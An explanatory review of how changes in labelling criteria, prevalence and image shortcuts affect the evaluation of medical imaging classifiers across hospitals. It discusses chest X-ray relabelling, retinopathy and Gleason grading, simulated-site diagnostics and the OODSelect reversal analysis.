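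Chen and colleagues describe a vaccine trial in which other researchers changed the labels. When radiologists at the point of care decided which children had pneumonia, the vaccine appeared to prevent 20.5% of cases. When researchers reread the X-rays using the WHO definition, the figure rose to 30.3%. If the vaccine had no effect on the cases that the WHO definition excluded, those cases would have made up about a third of the original ones (1 − 20.5/30.3 = 0.32). The trial did not use a classifier, so the change cannot have come from a shortcut. Chen and colleagues did not relabel images to rescore their own network.

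Chen and colleagues' one precaution against shortcuts was to crop out body parts such as the head, arms and abdomen. Cropping raised AUROC by 1% to 3%, but it would not remove a shortcut inside the chest. Two radiologists also looked at some of the network's errors. The missed pneumonias tended to be on X-rays where more radiation had reached the film, and the false alarms on X-rays where less had. Relabelling would not correct errors caused by exposure.

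### Rereading public labels and adding errors to them

In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues had three physicians and a radiologist judge whether random images from two public collections were normal or abnormal. Each physician read 100 images from each collection, and the radiologist read 200 from each, twice. The table shows how often their answers matched the public labels.

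| Reader | NIH | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 75% | 65% |
| Physician 2 | 65% | 77% |
| Physician 3 | 84% | 61% |
| Radiologist, first reading | 67.5% | 81% |
| Radiologist, second reading | 65% | 77% |

The researchers conclude that the public labels contain many errors, but part of the disagreement is about definitions. "No finding" in these collections means that a program found none of the listed conditions, not that the X-ray is normal. As Jang and colleagues point out, an X-ray with this label could show a cavity left by tuberculosis, which a doctor would call abnormal.

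The CheXpert figures are also hard to interpret. Of the 100 images chosen for the physicians, 85 were labeled abnormal, so always answering "abnormal" would have scored higher than all three physicians. The paper also reports that the radiologist's two readings agreed on 56% of the CheXpert images, which is impossible if both readings covered the same 200 images. Two readings that match the labels 81% and 77% of the time must agree on at least 58%.

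In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues flipped some of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. They used the two public collections and 15,783 X-rays from two Korean hospitals, where a radiologist had confirmed the labels with CT. Flipping 2% of the labels lowered AUROC by 0.097 on the Korean images, while flipping up to 16% made no significant difference on the public ones.

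Jang and colleagues infer that the public labels were already so noisy that a few more errors did not matter. This is possible, but their evidence is weak because they trained for only 20 passes through the data at each level of label flipping and did not repeat the runs. On the Korean images, AUROC fell more with 16% of labels flipped than with 32%, which suggests that chance affected the results. Random flips are also a poor model of concept shift, because hospitals with different criteria mostly disagree about borderline cases.

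Jang and colleagues also tested their networks against the radiologist's corrected labels, which is close to a relabelling test. The networks still did poorly on both collections, though slightly better on CheXpert, so errors in the test labels were not the only problem. The networks had been trained on uncorrected labels, and errors in those labels, a shortcut or too little training could each explain the rest of the poor performance. The researchers did not test for shortcuts.

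### Networks that relabel their own training data

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) had earlier tried to correct the NIH labels automatically in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*. They first trained several networks on the text-mined labels. They then marked an image as positive if its original label was positive or the networks' average score was high enough. Finally, they trained new networks, called CheXNeXt, on the revised labels.

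This procedure could add positive labels but not remove them, so it made the training criterion more lenient. The researchers judged the result against the majority vote of three specialist radiologists on 420 images. Performance improved on 11 findings and got worse on three. Training on the new labels produced new networks with different predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels on a score.

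Relabelling of this kind can also reinforce a shortcut. If the first networks detect chest drains, they will add pneumothorax labels to X-rays that show a drain beside a healed lung, and the next networks will learn from those labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not test for this, but in one X-ray that their network correctly classified as a pneumothorax, the heat map highlighted the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

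The study also scored the same readings under a changed criterion. Board-certified radiologists had a sensitivity of 0.573 for nodules and 0.495 for masses. When the researchers merged the two categories into "lung lesion", sensitivity was 0.667. The radiologists had often seen the spot but called it a nodule when the panel called it a mass.

### The same predictions against expert and machine-made labels

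The clearest demonstration that labels alone can change a score is in *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026), which studied segmentation (outlining structures in an image) rather than classification. The networks outlined the vertebrae and the discs between them in MRI scans of the neck, and the researchers measured their performance with the Dice score.

The scans came from CSpineSeg, a public collection from Duke University. Radiologists had reviewed and corrected the outlines for about 40% of the scans. A network trained on those expert outlines produced the collection's other outlines, which nobody checked.

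Juni and colleagues trained their main network on 318 scans with expert outlines and 480 with machine-made ones. They trained a second network on expert outlines only and used it to outline 76 test scans that neither network had seen. These scans also had expert outlines. The main network's Dice score was 0.897 against the expert outlines and 0.973 against the second network's.

The score was higher because the two networks had learned from many of the same expert outlines and so made similar mistakes. If both drew a vertebra slightly too large, that mistake would count as correct against the machine-made reference. Juni and colleagues call this label leakage, because the machine-made labels carry over information from the expert labels used in training.

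The collection's own machine-made labels seem to inflate scores by about as much. The main network averaged 0.947 on all 228 test scans and 0.897 on the 76 with expert outlines, so it must have averaged about 0.972 on the other 152.

The choice of reference also changed the results of a fairness test. None of 63 comparisons between patient groups showed a significant difference with expert outlines, but 11 did with machine-made outlines, all between age groups. The largest gap between age groups shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.6, but scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much, so even small gaps were significant.

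These results show a risk in automating a relabelling test. In the earlier worked example, Model 2 flags every X-ray with a chest drain, which is 140 of the new hospital's 1,000 images. Suppose its developers relabel the images using another network that was trained on data from the same hospital as Model 2 and has also learned to detect drains. That network would mark the same 140 images as positive. Against the new labels, Model 2's sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%, and the developers would wrongly blame its failure on the new hospital's labels.

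Juni and colleagues did not test for shortcuts. Their evidence comes from one hospital and one type of network, and the effect could be larger or smaller in classification.

### Relabelling reports with language models

A language model that is given only the reports avoids part of this problem, because it cannot copy an image classifier's mistakes. It should also make fewer errors than older programs. For example, Rafferty and Rajan show that CheXpert's program labelled a MIMIC-CXR report as positive for pneumonia, although the report's conclusion was that there was no consolidation to suggest pneumonia.

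In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from a public collection of chest CT scans for 18 abnormalities. Radiologists then reviewed every label that differed from the existing one. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, a majority vote of several language models matched the radiologists better than the existing labels or any single model did. This is good evidence that language models can correct errors made in extracting labels from reports, but it does not show whether hospitals write their reports by the same criteria.

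*Med-AR* (2026) compared seven language models, using the same prompt on reports from different hospitals in the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert datasets. The models all gave a negative answer for about 98% of the labels, so the study used kappa instead of simple agreement. Some disagreements were only about names. When a model did not mark "solitary pulmonary nodule", it marked "nodules" instead 96% of the time.

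The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash for the full relabelling because it included more findings than the other models. That choice made the criterion more lenient at both hospitals. The researchers warn that agreement between language models cannot reveal errors that all of them make.

*ORACLE-CT* (2026) relabelled abdominal CT reports from Duke to match the labels of another collection, MERLIN. It used two language models and kept a label only if both agreed. This probably removes some wrong labels, but it may also make the test easier by removing borderline patients, whose reports are harder to interpret.

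*HarMoE* (2026) combined several chest X-ray collections under a shared list of 229 conditions. It treated a condition as unknown, not negative, if a collection had no label for it. It also gave the network a separate component for each collection to absorb that collection's peculiarities, then removed these components after training. Those peculiarities could include a scanner's markings or a hospital's labelling habits, so the method may reduce both problems without showing which one was present.

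Hospitals' definitions of a disease can still differ when a language model labels all their reports with the same prompt. If radiologists at one hospital mention only lung collapses wider than 1 cm and those at another mention every collapse, a model that reads both sets of reports perfectly will reproduce the difference. To remove it, the reports would have to state the width of each collapse, or someone would have to look at the images. Relabelling reports also does not test whether a classifier relies on shortcuts.

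Researchers can also introduce labelling differences when they match labels across datasets. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses the lung congestion label in the TAIX-Ray dataset as a label for edema (fluid in the lung), although congestion is only the early stage of one kind of edema. Xu and colleagues made the same substitution and marked it as "lossy". On a radiologist's advice, Rafferty and Rajan counted every "lung lesion" in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as lung cancer, although not every lesion is a cancer.

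### Grading eyes and prostates

Differences in criteria are easier to identify when the rules are written down, as they are for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms* compares the rules for referring a patient to a specialist. Under the international scale, anything more than microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) warrants referral. The British NHS and Scottish scales require more advanced signs, such as multiple haemorrhages. A network that had learned the international rule perfectly would therefore produce false positives under the other two.

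The scales also differ on exudates (deposits from leaking blood vessels) near the centre of the retina. The NHS rule counts exudates within half an optic disc's width of the centre, while the Scottish and international rules count those within a full width. A network could therefore transfer well between the NHS and Scottish rules on haemorrhages, where the rules are similar, but badly on exudates.

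Some labelling rules count images as positive even when they show no disease. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, which used 200 photographs from a Singapore hospital, counted patients with poor-quality photographs as needing referral. A network trained on such labels would learn to flag blurred images, and those flags would count as errors at a hospital that retakes blurred photographs instead. The network would be using a shortcut, because blur is not a sign of retinopathy. The failure would also be a concept shift, since blur is part of the first hospital's criterion for referral and not the second's.

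Even with a single scale, graders may apply it differently. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* covers 1,001 eyes that ten doctors had graded routinely and three specialists then regraded on the same international scale. The specialists' majority vote set the reference grade, and the study excluded any eye to which all three gave different grades. The same predictions can be scored against both the routine and the reference grades, but a fair comparison must use only the remaining eyes for both.

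Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason system, which is based on the patterns cancer cells form in tissue. According to *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, experts have revised the definitions several times, and pathologists now interpret them differently. In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, four pathologists graded the same 425 biopsies. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 between the two prostate specialists and 0.69 between the two general pathologists, but only 0.50 to 0.59 between a specialist and a generalist. The higher agreement within each pair is consistent with specialists and generalists applying the system differently.

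Differences in laboratories and reference standards do not always make a classifier fail. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* reports on a competition with 10,616 biopsies, in which several algorithms did well on new patients from two continents. Their agreement with expert pathologists (kappa) was 0.862 in the United States and 0.868 in Europe, although both the laboratories and the reference standards differed. The algorithms therefore probably did not depend mainly on a shortcut from one laboratory, though the study did not test this directly. Specialists set the standard on both continents, so the algorithms might agree less well with general pathologists.

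### When the images and the labels both change

Most external tests change both the images and the reference standard, which makes a drop in performance much harder to explain. In *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence algorithm for classifying tuberculosis* (de Camargo, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a network for detecting any lung abnormality had an AUROC of 0.94 in its internal test. The researchers also tested it on 586 images from other collections, with new labels from thoracic radiologists. It flagged only 36% of the abnormal images but correctly classified 99.5% of the normal ones as normal. Possible causes include a stricter criterion for abnormality in the training data, a poorly chosen threshold, or a difference in how the images were made.

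Their tuberculosis network had the opposite problem, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 48%. For training, the researchers counted several signs in PadChest as tuberculosis, including calcified granulomas and scars from old infections. The radiologists who labelled the test images judged whether each X-ray was compatible with tuberculosis. If their standard was stricter than the one used for training, even a network that had learned its training labels perfectly would raise false alarms.

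A shortcut could also have caused those false alarms. One of the training collections, TB Portals, had 1,129 positive images and only 170 negative ones, so the network could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease. The test included images from both TB Portals and PadChest. The researchers asked doctors whether the heat maps marked the right places, but they did not test whether the network recognised the source of an image.

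Also scoring the same predictions against the report-based labels that the PadChest and BRAX images already had would have isolated the effect of the labels with little extra work. Comparing false alarms between collections, among images that the radiologists judged free of tuberculosis, could have shown whether the network was responding to an image's source.

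## Simulated sites in which the cause of failure is known

A real hospital may differ from the training site in its scanner, patients and labelling rule all at once. In a simulation, researchers can change only one of these and see which measurements detect the change. Ianatchkova did this in the Delft thesis that separates the true state from the recorded label, building pairs of sites, A and B, first from random numbers and then from hip X-rays. Ianatchkova also changed the labelling rule, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues had simulated shifts without altering any labels.

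### Three diagnostics

The thesis compares the images from two sites using a site classifier, a model trained to predict which site an image came from. If the sites supply equal numbers of images, an accuracy near 0.5 means the classifier detected no difference between the two sets. A concept shift on its own changes the labelling rule but not the images, so it should leave the accuracy near 0.5.

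The thesis also compares the share of positive labels at each site. A difference could mean that one site has sicker patients or that it uses a looser standard for a positive label. Equal shares do not rule out either, because the two effects can cancel out.

Finally, Ianatchkova trains one model at each site and tests both models at both sites. This two-way test measures accuracy or AUROC, and also the direction of the errors:

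net direction = P(prediction > label) − P(prediction < label)

With yes-or-no labels, net direction is the share of images that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. It also equals the share of images the model flags minus the share with a positive label.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Suppose hospitals A and B each have the X-rays from the earlier relabelling example: 600 normal, 200 with a mild pneumothorax and 200 with a severe one. A counts only the severe cases as positive, while B counts both mild and severe cases. Each hospital's model has learned that hospital's rule perfectly.

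1. Model A flags only the 200 severe cases.
2. At hospital B, 400 X-rays have positive labels. Model A misses the 200 mild cases and raises no false alarms, so it under-predicts, with a net direction of −0.2.
3. Model B flags all 400 cases.
4. At hospital A, only 200 X-rays have positive labels. Model B raises 200 false alarms and misses nothing, so it over-predicts, with a net direction of +0.2.

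In this example, net direction equals the difference between the hospitals' shares of positive labels (20% and 40%), so the two-way test adds no information beyond those shares. The test is useful when the patients may also differ. If hospital B used A's rule but had 400 severe cases and 600 normal X-rays, 40% of its labels would again be positive. Model A would flag all 400, and the net direction would be zero.

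### Synthetic patients

In the first set of simulations, each patient has a true severity, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The models have two inputs. One is the severity plus noise (standard deviation 0.5), which represents a sign of the disease, and the other is a nuisance feature unrelated to the disease. At site A, the label is positive if the severity is at least 0. Ianatchkova generated 5,000 patients per site and used logistic regression for all the models.

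Site B differs from site A in its severity threshold for a positive label (−0.7), its patients' average severity (0.7), or both. In another condition, its scanner lowers the disease feature by 1 for every patient. The table gives the approximate values expected in very large samples.

| Change at site B | Site classifier accuracy | Positive labels at B | Net direction, A's model at B | Net direction, B's model at A |
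|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lower label threshold | 0.50 | 76% | −0.26 | +0.28 |
| Sicker patients | 0.62 | 76% | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Lower threshold and sicker patients | 0.62 | 92% | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Disease feature lowered by the scanner | 0.67 | 50% | −0.31 | +0.31 |

The second and third rows best show what the method can do. Site B has the same share of positive labels in both rows, but only the change in threshold produces large errors in opposite directions.

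The thesis describes these directions the other way round, with A's model over-predicting at B and B's model under-predicting at A. But B is the more lenient site here, because it also labels patients with severities between −0.7 and 0 as positive. A's model flags about 50% of patients at B, where 76% have positive labels, so it must under-predict. The description would be correct if B were the stricter site, as in an earlier example. The caption to the thesis's results mentions only a reversal, which is true either way.

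Ianatchkova also varied B's threshold and reported net directions from about −0.35 to 0.50. By the same arithmetic, the two extremes should be almost equal in size, so at least one figure is probably imprecise, though the reversal does not depend on either.

### A nuisance feature that leaks the label

Two further conditions change the nuisance feature. In one, its average at site B rises from 0 to 2. A classifier can then identify the site correctly about 84% of the time, but the disease models are hardly affected because the feature does not predict disease at either site.

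In the other condition, the nuisance feature at site B equals the recorded label plus noise. It works like a mark that staff add to positive images, and a model trained at B learns to use it as a shortcut. At site A the feature is unrelated to the label, so the shortcut fails there. Ianatchkova reports a substantial loss of accuracy between sites. The size of the loss depends on the amount of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, B's model is right for about 68% of patients at A, compared with 85% for a model that ignores the feature. If the standard deviation is 1, B's model is right for about 82%.

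The model trained at A never learned the shortcut, so it does as well at B as at A. The harm is therefore one-sided, whereas a change in threshold causes opposite errors in the two directions. When Ianatchkova removed the nuisance feature from the data, the results returned almost to normal. This was possible only because the simulation's designer knew which feature to remove.

However, some shortcuts would produce mirrored errors. Suppose sicker patients' X-rays come out darker at both hospitals, both models rely on darkness, and B's machine makes every image lighter. A's model would flag too few patients at B, and B's model would flag too many at A. The calculation is the same as for the bottom row of the table, where the labelling rule never changed. Net direction alone would suggest a concept shift, and only the site classifier's result would be a reason to doubt it.

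### Hip X-rays

The second set of simulations uses 6,724 hip images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of joint disease. Readers had graded them on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 for no osteoarthritis to 4 for severe disease. Site A counts grade 2 or above as positive, so about 7% of its labels are positive. Site B uses the same images with one or two deliberate changes. Ianatchkova trained a ResNet-18 network at each site.

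Even when tested at its own site, A's network had a net direction of 0.12, so it must have flagged about 19% of the images, when only 7% had positive labels. The thesis advises comparing the other results with this baseline of 0.12 instead of with zero.

In the simulated concept shift, site B counted grade 1 or above as positive. The site classifier's accuracy was 0.51, as expected when both sites have the same images. Net direction was −0.02 for A's network at B and 0.18 for B's network at A. Relative to the baseline, the network from B, the more lenient site, over-predicted and the network from A under-predicted, as derived above.

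Of these two numbers, only the 0.18 is informative, because it depends on what a second network learned. The drop of 0.14 was certain in advance. A's network makes the same predictions whichever labels are used to score it, and B's rule relabelled about another 14% of the images as positive, each of which either removed a false alarm or added a miss. The 0.18 is 0.06 above the baseline, or about 60 of the 1,008 test images, and some of that difference could be due to chance in training.

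To simulate a prevalence shift, Ianatchkova kept site A's rule and removed 80% of the grade 0 images from site B. The share of positive labels was similar to that in the concept shift condition, and the site classifier did little better than guessing (0.53). Neither measurement distinguished the two conditions, but net direction did, because it was small and similar in both transfers after the prevalence shift. This result is the thesis's best evidence for the two-way test. It also shows that a site classifier can miss a large change in the mix of patients.

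The results are less clear when both changes occur together, as they might at a real hospital. Net direction was −0.24 for A's network at B and 0.09 for B's network at A. Ianatchkova takes the opposite signs as evidence of the new labelling rule. But both values are below the baseline of 0.12, so by the advice in the thesis there is no clear reversal.

In the last condition, site B's images were blurred and had less contrast. The site classifier identified them perfectly (1.0), while net direction stayed positive in both transfers and AUROC hardly changed. The blur evidently did not hide the signs of osteoarthritis, so the experiment did not test the harder case from the synthetic data, where a change in the disease feature looked like a change in labelling.

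### Applying the diagnostics to real hospitals

The hip experiments include no shortcut, so the thesis shows that net direction can separate a concept shift from a prevalence shift in real images, but not that it can separate a concept shift from a shortcut. To test the latter, researchers could put a small mark on most of site B's positive images and repeat the two-way test.

Real hospitals also usually produce distinguishable images. Rafferty and Rajan's network could identify the source collection of almost any chest X-ray, so a site classifier would usually detect a difference whether or not the labelling rule had changed. Ianatchkova suggests adjusting the images until the site classifier can no longer tell the sites apart, checking that the disease models still work at their own sites, and then repeating the tests. Ianatchkova did not try this on the hip images in the thesis.

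Some differences in appearance cannot be safely corrected for. Castro and colleagues use the term "manifestation shift" for cases where the same disease affects the anatomy differently in two groups of patients. They note that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about what those differences are. If early osteoarthritis were less visible in one hospital's patients, a network trained at the other hospital would under-predict it there, just as it would if the first hospital's labelling rule were more lenient.

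Ianatchkova's choice of which boundary to move is at least realistic. Baltay and colleagues had 50 knee X-rays from the same initiative regraded. Of the 25 originally graded 0, 19 became grade 1 or above, and none of the other 25 became grade 0. If grade 1 or above counts as positive, the share of positive images would rise from 50% to 88% without any change in the written rule.

### Three national rules for the same photographs

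Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, introduced a known difference in referral criteria. They turned the published English, international and Italian rules for referring patients with diabetic retinopathy into computer code, then applied the code to photographs in which experts had marked the lesions. Of 927 photographs, 310 had a clear answer under all three sets of rules. Of these 310, 54.2% met the criteria for referral under the English rules, 69.7% under the Italian rules and 71.9% under the international rules.

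They trained one ResNet-18 network on each set of labels and scored each network against all three sets. The table gives the accuracy on photographs held out from training.

| Training labels | English labels | International labels | Italian labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.3% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| International | 81.3% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| Italian | 85.2% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

Switching between the English rule and either of the others lowered scores by 8 to 13 percentage points. Within each row the photographs and predictions are the same, so only the labels can explain the difference. Where two sets of labels disagreed, the networks' predictions matched the rule they had learned 75% to 85% of the time. This is strong evidence that networks learn a particular criterion, and that differences between real criteria can noticeably lower a score.

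The size of the effect depends on the researchers' assumption that no patient had a thickened retina, which a colour photograph cannot show. Without that assumption, the English rule gives no definite answer for any of the photographs on which it had disagreed with the other rules. The researchers also left out more than half of the photographs because at least one rule was unclear on them, so the figures may not apply to ordinary patients.

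In these 310 photographs, every patient referred under the English rule was also referred under the other two. The rules therefore acted like different thresholds on one scale of severity, which is the kind of difference net direction can detect. But the full English and Italian texts sometimes rank patients in opposite orders. For an eye with a looped vein and no other findings, the English text prescribes routine screening and the Italian text a referral. For an eye with many small bulges and bleeds in one quarter of the retina, both prescribe an earlier check-up. The second eye is therefore more urgent than the first under the English text but less urgent under the Italian one. If two hospitals each counted 100 cases that the other did not, the false alarms and misses would cancel out, so net direction would be zero.

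### A label difference confined to one scanner

A planted label difference can become a shortcut. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. Radiologists had graded density from A to D, and the researchers counted C and D as dense. They then relabelled 30% of the grade C patients as not dense, but only within one group of images. The group was all the images from one manufacturer's machines in some runs and a random third of the images in others.

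A network could identify the maker perfectly (AUROC of 1.00) but could identify the random groups no better than chance (0.50). When the wrong labels were confined to Fujifilm machines, which supplied 2.7% of the images, sensitivity on correctly labelled Fujifilm test images fell from 0.923 to 0.750. It barely changed for the largest maker, Hologic. The network had apparently learned to apply a stricter criterion only to Fujifilm images. When the wrong labels were in a random group, sensitivity stayed at about 0.91 in every group.

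The Fujifilm result shows that a difference in labelling can make a network rely on an image's source, a possibility that Compton and colleagues' tests had left open.

The choice of threshold also had a large effect. When the wrong labels were in the Hologic group (89% of the images), sensitivity for that group was 0.898 if the researchers chose the threshold using correct labels, and 0.518 if they used the altered ones. They set the threshold to flag 10% of the negative images in a validation set. The altered labels counted many dense breasts as negative, so the threshold had to be higher to flag only 10%. A hospital that saw a sensitivity of 0.518 might conclude that the network could not recognise dense tissue, when most of the problem was the choice of threshold.

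### Random errors, different crops and different outlines

Some simulations of labelling differences flip labels at random, as Jang and colleagues did, rather than imitating a change of criterion. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, randomly flipped up to a quarter of the labels on 1,000 children's chest X-rays before training. AUROC fell by about 0.005 for each percentage point of wrong labels, and the rate was similar whether they flipped only positive labels, only negative ones or both. AUROC therefore did not indicate the direction of the errors, which net direction measures.

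Buetas Arcas, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating annotation shift in cancer classification using single image generative models*, use the term "annotation shift" for a change in how tightly an image is cropped around a lesion. They cropped mammograms either tightly or with three times the height and width. A network trained on tight crops had an AUROC for cancer of 0.948 on tight crops and 0.709 on wide ones. Training on wide crops and testing on tight ones gave 0.677. The diagnoses came from biopsies and stayed the same whatever the crop, so these results don't measure the effect of a different label criterion.

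Data from six multiple sclerosis trials come closer to a natural experiment on labelling. In *Rethinking Generalization*, Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022) studied networks that outline lesions on brain scans. Each trial used about 80 scanners, and the researchers reprocessed all the scans until the trials' brightness values were nearly indistinguishable. Experts made the reference outlines by correcting a program's output, and the trials used different versions of that program.

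A network trained on one trial had a Dice score of 0.784 on new patients from that trial, 0.776 to 0.779 on two other trials, and 0.646 to 0.681 on the remaining three. The trials fell into two groups that matched the versions of the labelling process better than the type of multiple sclerosis. For example, one trial of patients with secondary progressive disease grouped with two trials of the relapsing form rather than with the other secondary progressive trial. The labelling process is therefore a more likely cause of the lower scores than differences between patients, although the researchers did not have the same scans outlined under both versions.

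They also trained a single network on all six trials, with a small set of parameters specific to each trial. Switching only those parameters changed the style of the outlines. On one trial's scans, the Dice score was 0.744 with that trial's own parameters and 0.667 with another's. In one example scan, the parameters from the second group produced larger outlines around some big lesions but missed a lesion near the middle of the brain. This kind of labelling difference adds both false positives and misses, so net direction could be close to zero even though the two sets of labels clearly differ.

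## Patterns across thousands of models

Developers who train many models on the same data can check whether the models that do best at the training hospital also do best at a new one. A shortcut raises a model's accuracy where it was trained and lowers it where the shortcut fails. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, the best models at the first hospital would be the worst at the second. In the earlier worked example, the classifier that relied on the portable machine's marker was more accurate than the other classifier at site A but less accurate in the artefact scenario at site B.

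### Accuracy on the line

Such reversals are uncommon in standard tests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, land use in satellite images and animals in camera-trap pictures. Accuracy on data like the training data strongly predicted accuracy on data from elsewhere. When the two are plotted against each other, the models lie close to a rising line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". The pattern held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, but was weaker in a few cases, including the Camelyon17 tissue slides.

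This pattern can appear even when models rely on spurious correlations, because each model's external accuracy is an average over thousands of images. Suppose a shortcut misleads models on 10% of the images at a new hospital. The models that rely on it most could do worst on those images and still have the highest overall accuracy, if they are better on the other 90%. Researchers have nonetheless often taken the pattern as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice.

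### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of external images on which the better models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, is named after "out-of-distribution" data, which differ from the training data.

The method starts with a large table, X, which has a row for each model and a column for each external image. An entry is 1 if the model classified the image correctly and 0 if not. A list *a* holds each model's internal accuracy, and a list *s* holds a weight for each image, which is 1 if the image is in the subset and 0 if it is not. For a subset of S images, X*s*/S gives every model's accuracy on that subset. OODSelect looks for the weights that minimise

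corr(Φ⁻¹(*a*), Φ⁻¹(X*s*/S)) + λ(Σ*ⱼ* *sⱼ* − S)²

The first term is the Pearson correlation between internal accuracy and accuracy on the subset. It is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so differences near 0% or 100% count for more. The second term is a penalty that keeps the subset at the intended size.

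There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so OODSelect lets each weight take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, much as training adjusts a network. This method is not guaranteed to find the most negative correlation possible, so a larger reversed subset may exist.

With thousands of images to choose from, a search could find a reversal that was only a coincidence among the models it used. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore divided the models at random. They used 60% to search for the subset of images, another 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlation they reported. All three groups used the same images, so a negative correlation means that the reversal also holds for new models of a similar kind on those images, but not that it would hold on new images.

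### The chest X-ray experiment

The largest reversal was in chest X-rays. The researchers trained 1,800 models on images from CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR to predict "finding" (some abnormality from a list) or "no finding". The models used more than 35 network designs and varied in settings, pretraining and data augmentation. The researchers tested them externally on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR. They split the models 60/20/20 and reported results for one of the 20% groups, which contained 360 models.

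The table gives the correlation between internal accuracy and accuracy on MIMIC-CXR subsets of different sizes. For comparison, the researchers also selected random images and the images that models misclassified most often.

| Images in the subset | Share of all images | Chosen by OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | 10% | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
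| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 40,000 | 56% | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Across all the images, models that performed better at the training hospitals clearly performed better on MIMIC-CXR too. But on a subset of 40,000 images, more than half of the total, the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed.

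The paper gives two correlations for the subset of 55,000. A graph in the main text shows −0.60 (0.86 for the full set), while the full list of results in the appendix has −0.46 (0.85 for the full set). The two subset values differ by 0.14, which is the listed standard error. Both are below −0.3, the cut-off the researchers suggest for deciding how large a subset to use.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT News article, reports the result more strongly. In it, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the model that performs best on average could perform worst on 6% to 75% of the new data. For chest X-rays, the upper end of that range overstates the result. A correlation of −0.46 is a tendency with many exceptions, and the nearly complete reversal extends to about 56% of the images.

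In their October 2025 preprint, the researchers describe accuracy on the line as "often" a product of averaging over different kinds of image, but in the later conference abstract they write, slightly more cautiously, that it "can be".

### What the controls rule out

Random subsets kept a positive correlation, so taking fewer images does not cause a reversal. The researchers also repeated the analysis using different network families in the search and the final test, so if the search used ResNets, the final test did not. The correlations weakened but the conclusion was the same, so the reversal is not specific to one design.

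A few unusual models can dominate a Pearson correlation, so the researchers also calculated Spearman's rank correlation. The two were close for chest X-rays (−0.97 and −0.98 for the subset of 40,000), but not always for tissue slides. On 20,000 images from one Camelyon17 hospital, the Pearson correlation was −0.84 and Spearman's was 0.02, so the apparent reversal there probably came from a small number of models.

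Comparing OODSelect's selections with the images that models misclassify most often tests whether it simply found difficult cases. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the correlation on the most-misclassified images is near zero and rarely negative. This is only roughly true for chest X-rays, where the correlation fell to −0.44 at 7,500 images and rose to 0.84 at 55,000. But the correlations on OODSelect's selections were lower at every listed size up to 65,000 images, mostly by a wide margin, so difficulty alone does not explain them.

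The listed correlation is exactly 0.00 for subsets of up to 1,000 of the most misclassified images, probably because every model got all of those images wrong, leaving no differences in accuracy to compare. When hundreds of varied models all disagree with a label, the image may be extremely hard to read, or the label may be wrong.

The researchers tried choosing the external images that looked least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. This did not reveal the strong reversals found with OODSelect, so unfamiliar appearance alone does not explain them. However, the researchers give figures only for sketches and photographs of everyday objects, not X-rays.

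These controls make chance, difficulty and the choice of network less likely explanations. None of them changed a label, though, so a difference in labelling could produce the same results.

### Which X-rays were over-represented

Salaudeen and colleagues compared the selected X-rays with the whole MIMIC-CXR test set. The two differed significantly in their proportions of men and women, of racial groups, and of the labels "support devices" and "pleural other", which covers less common abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. Jarvis also names enlarged cardiomediastinum, the label on which a network had failed among American veterans.

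These differences are consistent with networks relying on shortcuts, such as chest drains and other devices. Networks can also recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, so race could be another shortcut. Disease was also more common in some of the four training collections than in others, and Zech and colleagues found that such differences can lead networks to use an image's source as a shortcut.

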